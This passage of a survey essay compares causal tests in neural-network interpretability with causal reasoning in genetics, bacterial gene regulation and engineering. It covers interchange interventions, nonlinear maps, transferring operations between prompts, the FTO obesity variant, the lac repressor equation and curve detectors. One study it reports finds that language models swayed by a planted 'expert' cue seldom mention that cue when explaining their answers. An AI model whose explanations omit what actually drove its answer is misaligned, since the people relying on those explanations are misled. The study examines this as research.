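That calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), for an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine carrier passes. But the diagonal of the first two units has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes too. Because only one direction affects the output in this network,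 the test does not distinguish a genuine carrier from a spurious one.

Both groups acknowledge another reason the toy network is a poor guide. If we describe its hidden layer using rotated axes, the diagonal takes over the role of the third unit. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues reply that heads and MLPs in a real transformer have natural boundaries between them because they do different kinds of work, and that a similar rotation would have to mix activations across those boundaries.

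The other objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Wu and colleagues argue that a swap that changes 4.2% of answers fails to find any structure in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right. In their own work on Alpaca, they report accuracies of around 85%, even on inputs unlike those in training. Their criticism is fair if the MLP result is taken as an alignment. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a task, so a single one that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection is also weaker against the swaps for facts, many of which changed the answer.

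The two sides agree about what happens in the network and disagree mainly about what to call it. The most important result for the claim that the layer 8 MLP carries the order of the names comes from swapping the whole MLP activation. If the layer normally supplied that information, the swap should have pushed the model towards the wrong name, but it did the opposite. The layer could still contain two signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think strong signals are unlikely to cancel so exactly in layer after layer.

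### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations, which assumes that the network stores variables along directions. If networks can store variables in more complicated ways, it seems natural to allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, the test becomes empty. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some map makes every interchange intervention give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

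- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as strings of text do.
- Every layer has a different state for every input, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

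These conditions are weak. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The adding network shows roughly why the result is true. Every input leaves a distinct state, so the map can work like an enormous lookup table that identifies the input from the state. After a swap that combines a sum of 9 with a third number of 3, the table can supply whatever state makes the network output 12. The map has then done the addition, and the network only had to be able to output 12.

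The experiments show that such maps can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, using an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order of the names. They used a reversible neural network as the map. With eight layers, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model started to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Maps also worked on untrained models of every other size tested and, less well, on fully trained small models that never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

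More flexible maps also changed the conclusions about where a variable is. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, the accuracy of rotations fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are no longer there. Accuracy did not drop when the map was the reversible network.

A flexible map can carry out the algorithm by itself, just as a flexible probe can learn its task. Researchers never agreed on how complex a probe may be, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit for maps either.

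One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, because the next layer of a network takes weighted sums of its input. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself contribute some of the accuracy. Allowing only linear maps would also miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, although Geiger and colleagues know of no example in a pretrained large language model.

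In a different reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new cases. For example, if an algorithm explains how a network decides whether a price lies between two limits, the same variables should still match the network when the prices are in Turkish lira.

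Sutter and colleagues' results support this requirement. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when all the names were new, as it would be for a lookup table with no entries for those names. Geiger and colleagues also find it reassuring that the maps were hard to learn, but this applies mainly to the algorithm that copies the first input, for which accuracy stayed at around 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to a map that was too small, and maps for the other algorithms were not hard to find.

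Neither reply deals with the subspace illusion, because the direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear and worked on new names and templates. Testing on new cases reveals when a map has memorised its training examples, but detecting a dormant route requires swapping the whole layer or checking the disconnected part. Random weights are a useful baseline for both problems, since the flexible maps and the illusory directions also worked with random weights. Several algorithms may still fit a network after all of these checks.

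### Moving an operation to another prompt

Interchange interventions can also test whether a component carries an operation, such as adding rather than subtracting. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads that carry such operations in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and times.

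Quirke asked four questions about each head or group of heads. Does removing it harm one kind of task more than the others? Can a simple classifier identify the task from its activations? If the head is removed, does restoring its original activation on the same prompt undo the harm? Does moving its activation to a different prompt also transfer the operation?

In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on time arithmetic by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other kind of task was 0.486 nats. Classifiers could identify the kind of task from the selected heads' activations. For the leading head of the five, restoring its activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it only on the answer repaired 6%. Many researchers would take these results as good evidence that the head helps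 select the operation.

Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carries "add", the model's answer to "What time is it 3 hours before 5?" should shift from 2 towards 8. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts used the same operation. Implausible answers unrelated to addition also became more likely. The activation carried over much of the source prompt's context, but the rise is not evidence that "add" was part of it.

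The study used several controls, each for a different way of being misled:

- In the same-computation control, both prompts ask for the same operation but differ in other ways. A similar effect here means that the swap moves general context.
- In the same-answer control, the prompts ask for different operations that have the same answer. A similar effect here suggests that the swap moves something linked to the answer.
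- In the same-prompt control, the head receives its own activation back. Any effect would indicate a fault in the procedure.
- A random change of matching size serves the same purpose as in steering experiments.

Quirke also required the model's preferred answer to change, since a small shift in probability shows influence but not a change of operation.

None of the heads tested passed. In several cases, restoring the activation repaired almost all the damage on the original prompt, but moving it to another prompt did almost nothing or had the opposite effect:

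| Model and task | Component | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in the source answer on another prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | one head | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | one head | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | another head | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | one head | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | five heads | 98% | −0.006 |

The closest result to a success involved a group of directions in another Qwen head that carried information about ordering, such as "largest" and "smallest". Amplifying the group's signal in a later layer raised the source answer by up to 0.222, and stronger amplification had larger effects. But the preferred answer never changed on prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and same-answer controls could move by a similar amount.

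A failed transfer is weak evidence unless the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran positive controls. The first used a *function vector*, which researchers make by averaging a model's activations over prompts that contain worked examples of a task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt that does not specify the task can make the model perform it. In Qwen, a function vector for comparisons raised the success rate on such prompts from 26.7% to 80.0%. So some internal states do carry a task between contexts, and the method can detect them. But when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer.

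This limits what the control can establish, because the experiments on heads were also attempts to override an explicit instruction. Quirke therefore trained a tiny transformer from three different random starts to add or subtract according to a cue. In one version, a compact state carried the operation, and adding the right direction switched the operation in 94% of cases, against 33% for the best random control. The other two versions did not form such a state, so the method could not be tested on them. The successful version shows that an instruction can be overridden, but it is a toy model, and the intervention changed the residual stream rather than a head.

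A further experiment in Qwen used expressions such as (a + b) × c. Quirke found a direction that clearly distinguished an inner plus from an inner minus, and added it while the model wrote its answer. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials switching plus to minus and 0 of 32 switching minus to plus, which puts the true rate for each below about 11% with 95% confidence. For one of the two switches, the intervention barely affected the output, so that result is weaker evidence.

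The study supports well the narrow conclusion that a head can be necessary, readable and repairable on its own prompt without any evidence that it carries the operation to another prompt. It doesn't show that these models lack a portable state for operations. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task and fixed templates, and most of the tests moved only attention heads. An operation might depend on several heads together with MLPs, or later layers might recompute it from the words of the new prompt. If the word "before" is still in the prompt, other heads can still attend to it, so a head that does help to select subtraction could fail this test.

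### Controls for a particular variable

In the adding network, moving a state with the same sum should change nothing. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes making a comparison of this kind standard. Whatever effect an experimenter reports for a variable, they should run the same procedure with the variable's identity removed, and count only the excess:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

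The test case was whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their choice, they seldom mentioned the expert. The cue might still have influenced the computation behind the explanation, and only an intervention inside the model could show whether it did.

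One test moved activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the explanation run's output by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the expert had named, so the shift is little evidence that the cue was transferred. An improved version of the test estimated the part of the effect specific to the cue at −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so a small specific effect remains possible.

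In a second test, Eftekharizadeh found directions that distinguished the options the expert might name, then removed the activations' component along them. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the directions recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Removing them had a clear effect, though only about 0.28% as large as that of changing the cue itself. The effect was larger than that of removing random directions drawn to match the typical pattern of activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named and found new directions by the same procedure. Removing these reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of removing the original directions. A comparison with random directions alone would therefore have made the result look specific to the cue.

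Scrambled labels are a stricter control because the resulting directions come from the same fitting procedure but lack the link to the cue. They are not a perfect match, since scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. Because the original effect was tiny, the comparison also provides little evidence about variables that strongly influence the output.

The third proposal is to measure how much each intervention changes the activations, because removing two directions of the same length can change them by different amounts. If an activation has a value of 6 along one direction and 2 along another, removing the first changes it three times as much as removing the second. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes along the real and scrambled directions were similar in size, so a difference in size does not explain why the scrambled directions did so well.

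The study's one positive result is open to doubt. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, swapping along the cue directions had a larger effect than swapping along scrambled or random directions, and it met the criterion set in advance. The effect was about 0.05% as large as that of changing the cue. But the changes along the cue directions were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and about twelve times as large as those along the random ones, which could explain the difference. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer that the model was explaining, so the effect might reflect agreement rather than the particular option. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass, states both problems, and leaves a test with changes of equal size to a separate study.

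## From an implicated gene to a predictive account in genetics

Geneticists also depend on matched controls, because every human genome contains many variants that look capable of causing disease. A variant is a place where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. When a patient has many rare variants, it is easy to find one that could plausibly explain the disease. One analysis covered 406 published mutations for severe diseases that were found in the genomes of 104 people. It found that 122 of the mutations were either common variants or had no direct evidence of causing disease.

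MacArthur, Manolio and colleagues (2014), in *Guidelines for investigating causality of sequence variants in human disease*, cite that result as a reason for stricter standards. Their guidelines cover rare variants with fairly large effects, and they give five terms fixed meanings:

| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Associated | significantly more common in people with the disease than in matched controls | whether this variant or a neighbouring one is responsible |
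| Damaging | alters the normal level or biochemical function of a gene or its product | whether the change matters for the disease |
| Deleterious | reduces carriers' reproductive fitness | which disease or weakness reduces it |
| Implicated | has evidence consistent with a pathogenic role, with a defined level of confidence | whether it really has that role |
| Pathogenic | contributes mechanistically to the disease | whether it can cause the disease alone |

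"Implicated" has a stricter meaning in genetics than it does for a network component that correlates with a concept, because researchers must also state how confident they are. A variant can be damaging without being pathogenic, and healthy people carry many variants that disrupt a protein. *Exploring TTN variants as genetic insights into cardiomyopathy pathogenesis* describes a related scale that clinical laboratories use to grade variants, from "pathogenic" through "uncertain significance" to "benign".

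The guidelines ask researchers to work out how often a randomly chosen gene would give the same result. Four studies of 945 families with an autistic child found four new mutations of a protein-altering kind in the gene TTN. That sounds like a lot for one gene, but TTN has the longest protein-coding sequence in the genome, and chance alone predicts 1.96 such mutations. If they arise independently, the probability of at least four is

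1 − e^(−1.96) × (1 + 1.96 + 1.96²/2 + 1.96³/6) ≈ 0.14

The researchers rightly did not implicate TTN. By contrast, a study of Kabuki syndrome found seven new gene-disabling mutations in MLL2 among ten patients. The probability of this happening by chance is about 2 in 10²⁸. MacArthur and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.05/30,000, or about 1.7 in a million, for a search across 30,000 genes.

Experiments need the same comparison. Suppose a gene is suspected of causing short stature, and mice without it turn out small. This is weak support, because more than 30% of all mouse strains with a disabled gene are small.

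Evidence from a single family can also mislead. *The CACNA1B R1389H variant is not associated with myoclonus-dystonia* re-examined a variant that researchers had linked to a movement disorder because affected relatives shared it. The relatives also shared rare variants in two other genes, and the suspected variant showed no association with the disorder in a large European sample.

### Knockout, rescue and Koch's postulates

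Geneticists can check a knockout with a *rescue*, which puts a working copy of the gene back. If a cell grows abnormally after a knockout, the knockout procedure may have damaged something else, much as a brain lesion can disturb tissue outside its target. If adding the normal gene product restores normal growth, the loss of that product is the likely cause. Under the guidelines, rescue is evidence for both genes and variants, and evidence from a patient's own cells is often stronger than evidence from model systems.

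The microbiologist Stanley Falkow combined these tests in *Molecular Koch's Postulates Applied to Microbial Pathogenicity* (1988). Robert Koch's original criteria, from the nineteenth century, were for showing that a microbe causes a disease. Falkow's version is for showing that a gene helps a microbe to do so:

1. The trait under investigation occurs in disease-causing strains or species.
2. Disabling the gene linked to the trait measurably reduces the microbe's ability to cause disease.
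3. Restoring the gene restores that ability.

The first postulate excludes genes that a microbe needs for ordinary living. Hoiseth and Stocker reported in 1981 that *Salmonella* bacteria with a broken gene for making certain essential nutrients could no longer cause disease in mice. Such a gene can pass the second and third postulates, but it fails the first because harmless bacteria have it too. Similarly, programs other than Donkey Kong may need the "Donkey Kong transistor".

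Even when a gene meets all three conditions, the tests do not show whether its product helps the microbe enter cells, resist the immune system or make a toxin. Quirke's repairs to attention heads left a similar question unanswered.

### The FTO gene and obesity

In 2007, geneticists found that common variants in the gene FTO were associated with obesity. People with two copies of the risk variant weighed about 3 kilograms more than people with none, according to the review *RNAs and RNA-Binding Proteins in Immuno-Metabolic Homeostasis and Diseases*. FTO became known as the "fat mass and obesity-associated" gene, and mouse experiments supported the name by showing that the amount of FTO affected body weight.

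But these findings did not show that the variants affect FTO. The variants lie in introns, stretches of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein, and none of them alters a protein. Smemo, Tena and colleagues (2014), in *Obesity-associated variants within FTO form long-range functional connections with IRX3*, pointed out that nobody had directly connected the variants to FTO's activity or function. In human brain samples, the variants were associated with the activity of a distant gene, IRX3, but not with that of FTO. DNA folds, so a stretch inside one gene can touch and regulate a distant one. Mice without Irx3 weighed 25% to 30% less than normal. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* uses FTO as an example of why the gene nearest to a variant is often not the one it affects.

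The next problem was finding the responsible variant. The region contains 89 common variants spread over about 47,000 DNA letters, and Europeans usually inherit them as a block, so association alone can't show which one is responsible. In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (2015), Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues first looked for the cells in which the region is active. They searched 127 cell types and found an unusually long enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity, in the precursors of fat cells. Of eight candidate genes nearby, IRX3 and a related gene, IRX5, differed in activity between people with and without the risk version.

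A comparison of DNA across species then pointed to one variant, rs1421085, where the risk version has a C in place of a T. In the proposed mechanism, a protein called ARID5B binds to the DNA around the T and represses the enhancer. The C prevents this binding, so IRX3 and IRX5 become more active early in the cell's development. The precursors then tend to become white fat cells, which store energy, instead of beige fat cells, which burn it to produce heat.

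Claussnitzer and colleagues tested each link in human cells, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 to change the single letter:

| Change | Starting cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T to C | non-risk | IRX3 and IRX5 activity doubled |
| C back to T | the edited cells | activity returned to its low level |
| C to T | risk | activity fell to the non-risk level, and heat production rose 7-fold |
| Less ARID5B | non-risk | IRX3 and IRX5 rose to risk levels |
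| Less ARID5B | risk | no effect |
| Less IRX3 or IRX5 | risk | heat production rose 7-fold |
| More IRX3 or IRX5 | non-risk | heat production fell 8-fold |

The row with no effect is especially informative because if the C works by keeping ARID5B off the DNA, removing ARID5B should make no difference in cells that already have the C. Editing the C to a T also lowered IRX3 and IRX5 only when ARID5B was present. An account that merely linked the region to obesity would not have predicted either result. Editing also separated the effect of this letter from the effects of the other 88 variants, which had not been possible by comparing people. But these were cells in a dish, and the measurements of heat production after editing used cells from a single patient.

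### Mice with the altered letter

If the account extends to whole animals, mice with the C should burn less energy and gain more weight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The rs1421085 variant within FTO promotes thermogenesis*, found the reverse. They made two lines of mice with the C throughout the body and a third with it only in brown fat, which burns energy to keep an animal warm. On a high-fat diet, all three lines gained less weight than ordinary mice. The Fto gene was more active in all three, and reducing its activity in brown fat cells removed much of the cells' extra heat production. FTO may therefore contribute to the effect after all. Irx3 activity also rose clearly in one line, so a role for one gene doesn't rule out a role for the other.

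In 2025, *Mice harboring the obesity-associated SNP rs1421085 exhibit increased body weight*, by Sullivan, Flippo and colleagues, reported the result that Zhang's group had not found. Mice with the same DNA letter ate more, burned less energy and gained more weight on a fatty diet. Irx3 was more active in their brains, and raising its activity in one part of the hypothalamus was enough to increase appetite and weight.

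Temperature may explain some of this conflict. Sullivan and colleagues kept their mice warm enough that they did not burn extra energy for heat, which is closer to how people live. When Zhang and colleagues surgically removed brown fat from between the shoulder blades, their mice with the C gained more weight than ordinary mice. The C might therefore reduce weight gain in mice with active brown fat and increase it otherwise. That would explain the conflicting weight results, but not how much of the effect passes through each gene or tissue.

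Laber, Forcisi and colleagues (2021), in *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry*, deleted 82 DNA letters around the site in mice. Males became slightly leaner on a high-fat diet, while females did not change. In the males, Irx3 activity fell to 0.65 times its normal level in precursor cells from fat under the skin and rose to 1.5 times normal in those from fat around the reproductive organs. The results confirm that the site influences Irx3 and Irx5, but a deletion is a poor test of the altered letter's effect because it removes part of the enhancer along with the place where ARID5B would repress it.

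The single-letter change may not act alone either. *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues, 2021) reports four variants in the block that each increased the activity of a different enhancer. Two did so in both brain-derived cells and fat-cell precursors. Mice without Irx3 also had a weaker preference for sugar, which fits an effect on eating as well as on heat production.

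Even the direction of IRX3's effect is disputed. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* and *IRX3 Overexpression Enhances Ucp1 Expression In Vivo* both report that IRX3 promotes heat production, contrary to the 2015 account. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* reports lower heat production in human cells with the risk version, which supports the 2015 account. A 2026 review, *Genetic architecture of obesity and advances in precision pharmacotherapy*, still presents IRX3 and IRX5 as important mediators of the risk.

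The evidence that this DNA affects IRX3 and IRX5 is strong, and the editing experiments predicted the behaviour of one kind of cell well. But nobody could have used those experiments to predict reliably whether a mouse with the altered letter would become fatter or thinner.

### "Necessary and sufficient"

Claussnitzer and colleagues looked for a variant whose disruption is "necessary and sufficient" to disturb IRX3 and IRX5 in fat-cell precursors. Biologists often use this phrase when removing something abolishes an effect and adding it produces the effect. Yoshihara and Yoshihara object to this usage in *"Necessary and Sufficient" in Biology Is Not Necessarily Necessary* (2018). In logic, A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A, and sufficient for B if B occurs whenever A does, so A is both only if the two always occur together.

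The editing study shows how much the two meanings differ. Lowering ARID5B in non-risk cells raised IRX3 and IRX5 to risk levels even though the cells still had the T, so the altered letter is not logically necessary for the increase. It isn't logically sufficient either, because mature fat tissue from people with the risk version shows no such increase. The experiments support the narrower claim that in these precursor cells, with ARID5B present, changing the letter in either direction changes the activity of both genes.

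Yoshihara and Yoshihara suggest "indispensable and inducing" instead, which avoids the claim that A and B always occur together. "Indispensable" can still mislead if the experimenter has tested only one set of conditions, as with the monkeys whose decisions recovered while area LIP was still silent. Naming the cells, the conditions and the size of the change is more reliable.

### Biochemical activity and function

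In 2012, the ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported that it could assign "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. A stretch of DNA counted toward the 80% if, in at least one type of cell, it was copied into RNA, bound certain proteins, or had packaging with certain chemical features.

Graur, Zheng and colleagues attacked this definition in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). They estimated that natural selection preserves less than 10% of the genome. If 80% is functional, at least 70% of the genome must have functions that mutations can't harm, which they considered absurd. They wanted "function" to mean an effect for which selection has preserved the DNA. By that definition, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make its beating sound.

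A further objection is that the tests lacked a baseline. A protein that recognises a particular six-letter sequence will find it by chance about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters. Random DNA as long as the human genome, 3 billion letters, would contain over 700,000 such sites. Sean Eddy's *The ENCODE Project: Missteps Overshadowing a Success* (2013) therefore proposed putting long stretches of random DNA into human cells and running the same tests on them. Testing probes on the random BERT provides the same kind of baseline.

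Enhancer activity is common in the obesity region. Sobreira and colleagues tested short pieces of DNA around 87 of its variants. 21 pieces acted as enhancers in precursors of fat cells, and 18 did in brain-derived cells. But only five of the variants changed an enhancer's activity in either type of cell, and a second test confirmed the effect for four. Activity in the other pieces could not explain why one version of the DNA is riskier than the other.

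Evolutionary evidence is also an imperfect guide to function. A recently evolved element may have had little time to leave a trace, and selection barely acts on diseases of old age. In *Defining Functional Elements in the Human Genome* (2014), Kellis, Wold and colleagues, many of them ENCODE members, argued for combining biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence. They accepted that biochemical activity alone does not show that DNA matters to the organism. A catalogue of biochemical activity is still useful for finding candidates, and Claussnitzer and colleagues used one to find the right cells.

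### An equation for repression

Bacterial genetics has produced an account that makes numerical predictions. The lac repressor is a protein in *E. coli* that binds to a short site at the start of a gene and blocks the enzyme that copies the gene into RNA. The account predicts the fold-change, which is the gene's activity with the repressor divided by its activity without it.

The prediction comes from counting the places where a repressor can be. One that is not on its own site is usually somewhere else on the chromosome, which has N = 4.6 million positions. Let E be the energy of binding to the site compared with an average position (negative if binding to the site is tighter), k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. A repressor is e^(−E/kT) times as likely to be on its site as on any one other position. With R repressors and N other positions, the odds that the site is occupied are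 (R/N)e^(−E/kT). If the copying enzyme binds only rarely, the gene's activity is proportional to how often the site is free, so

fold-change = 1 / (1 + (R/N)e^(−E/kT))

Garcia and Phillips measured the binding energies in *Quantitative Dissection of the Simple Repression Input–Output Function* (2011). For a site called O2, E is −13.9 kT. Each complete lac repressor has two parts that can bind DNA, so a cell with 130 of them has R = 260. The odds are then

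(260 / 4,600,000) × e^13.9 ≈ 61.5

and the fold-change is 1/62.5, or 0.016. The repressor should cut the gene's activity to 1.6% of its full level. The same calculation for other repressor numbers and two other sites gives:

| Site and binding energy | R = 22 | R = 260 | R = 1,740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1, −15.3 kT | 0.045 | 0.0040 | 0.0006 |
| O2, −13.9 kT | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.0024 |
| O3, −9.7 kT | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

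A knockout would show only that activity rises without the repressor. The equation also predicts that 22 repressors will barely affect a gene with the O3 site but will reduce the activity of a gene with the O1 site by more than 95%.

To test the equation, Garcia and Phillips used it to calculate the number of repressors in several strains from the gene's measured activity, then counted the repressors using antibodies. The calculated and counted numbers agreed well across a roughly hundredfold range of repressor numbers and a nearly ten-thousandfold range of fold-changes. The energies came from measurements of gene activity, so a good fit to activity alone would have been partly circular, but the antibody counts provided an independent check.

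Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues went further in *Tuning Transcriptional Regulation through Signaling* (2018). They added IPTG, a chemical that makes the repressor let go of its site. Only a fraction p of the repressors stay active, so R becomes pR in the equation. At a concentration c,

p = (1 + c/A)² / [(1 + c/A)² + e^(−4.5)(1 + c/B)²]

A and B measure how tightly IPTG binds to the active and inactive forms of the repressor, respectively. The team estimated A at 139 micromolar and B at 0.53 micromolar, using one strain with the O2 site and R = 260. The remaining constant, 4.5, came from earlier work. The team then predicted the responses of 17 other strains, covering three sites and six repressor numbers, before measuring them.

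For example, at 50 micromolar IPTG, p is about 0.018. In a strain with the O1 site and R = 260, the predicted fold-change rises from 0.004 without IPTG to about 0.18 at that concentration. The predictions closely matched the measurements across the 17 strains, with somewhat larger discrepancies for the weakest site, O3. The team did not adjust the constants for each new strain, so each one was a further test of the equation.

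The equation is limited by two assumptions, that the copying enzyme binds weakly and that repressors greatly outnumber the sites competing for them. In a cell with many copies of the gene, the copies use up the repressors, and each copy is less repressed than the equation predicts. Brewster, Weinert and colleagues worked out the correction and tested it with the same kind of counting in *The Transcription Factor Titration Effect Dictates Level of Gene Expression* (2014).

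## Replacing a component with a written specification

Few parts of a cell have an equation as good as the one for repression. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) argued that biologists could publish 10,000 papers a year on cell death yet understand it less because they lacked such a quantitative language. Lazebnik imagined them trying to repair a broken transistor radio, knowing only that it should play music.

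The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One of them finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that the radio also needs, and shows that the radio can play without the rod. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands, so each camp's removal experiment was correct for one position of the switch.

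Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, its connections and what happens when it is removed, which lets them replace a visibly burnt part. But if the radio is silent because several adjustable parts are set wrongly, the catalogue is little help, since a badly set part looks the same as a well set one and has the same connections. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each part, so the engineer can calculate what the signal should be at any point and compare that with a measurement.

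This parable inspired Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, in which removing transistors gave misleading results. Jonas and Kording suggest that we would understand a brain region if we could describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Some engineers are already trying to build such replacements for sensory and memory systems.

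### What engineers put in a specification

One of the simplest circuits in a radio is a filter made of a resistor and a capacitor, which lets low tones through and weakens high ones. If a steady tone of frequency f goes in, a tone of the same frequency comes out, with its strength multiplied by

gain = 1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²), where f₀ = 1 / (2πRC)

R is the resistance and C the capacitance. With 1,600 ohms and 0.1 microfarads, f₀ is about 1,000 hertz. The gain is then 0.995 at 100 hertz, 0.71 at 1,000 and 0.10 at 10,000. If each part can differ from its printed value by up to 5%, the gain at 1,000 hertz will be between 0.67 and 0.74. The formula no longer holds if the voltage is high enough to destroy the capacitor.

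An engineer without a diagram can work out the formula from measurements, a procedure called *system identification*. The engineer feeds in known signals, records what comes out, chooses a form of equation and fits its constants, then tests the equation on signals not used in the fitting. For example, an engineer who estimated f₀ from tones of 500 and 2,000 hertz would predict a gain of 0.20 at 5,000 hertz and then measure the actual gain. The engineer also checks whether the remaining errors depend on the input. If they do, the equation has left something out.

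The same items can be written down for a component of a network:

| Item | Filter | Network component |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the voltage across two terminals | the activations it reads, or properties of the text or image |
| Transfer function | the gain formula | a rule that gives its activation or its effect on the output |
| Operating range | certain frequencies and voltages | the kinds of input that the rule covers |
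| Tolerance | 0.67 to 0.74 at 1,000 hertz | the largest error, or average error, that still counts as a match |
| Test | tones not used for fitting | inputs not used in writing the rule |

A label such as "French" supplies a rough version of the first two items and usually omits the rest.

### Curve detectors, drawn and rebuilt

An early candidate for replacement with a written specification was a family of ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron responds to curves of a particular orientation and that together they cover every orientation. Curves are convenient to study because a program can draw them with any orientation, radius or colour.

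On drawn curves, the neurons' activations reached up to 24 standard deviations above their average on ordinary images. As a curve turned away from a neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron's activation fell along a bell-shaped slope and another neuron's rose. Colour and brightness made little difference. An angle with one side where the curve would have been activated the neurons weakly, and rounding off its corner strengthened the response. These responses are expected of a curve detector, but not of an arbitrary shape detector.

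The results on photographs were less clear. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how active a chosen neuron was on each. Patches that activated the neuron strongly almost always contained curves. But the neuron was active on about 11% of patches, mostly weakly, and the researcher could see no curve in many of the weak cases. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and they did find faint curves that the labeller had missed in some patches. Even so, the specification "curve" would leave much of the neuron's activation unexplained. It would also need a wide tolerance, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

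In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues read from the weights how the network builds these neurons out of detectors for lines and smaller curves. They then rebuilt the circuit in a new network, setting its roughly 50,000 parameters by hand. The artificial curve neurons responded much like the originals to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, but they did not reproduce the originals' tolerance for different colours and textures. By Jonas and Kording's criterion, the team understood how the neurons respond to line drawings, but only partly how they respond to photographs.

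*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) suggests that ten separate neurons were an awkward choice of component. It fitted InceptionV1's activations with small blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block covered curves of every orientation, whereas each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. A block can represent a continuous quantity, here the angle θ, as a position on a closed loop. This block also contained a second signal that varies with 2θ and so repeats every 180 degrees, which matches the behavior of some curve neurons that respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version. A specification for the block would take the angle as its input, and nobody would have to decide where one neuron's concept ends and the next begins.

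### A formula for addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave a complete formula for a very small network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

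They found that the network turns each number into angles. For a frequency k, the number n becomes the angle 2πkn/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It adds two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

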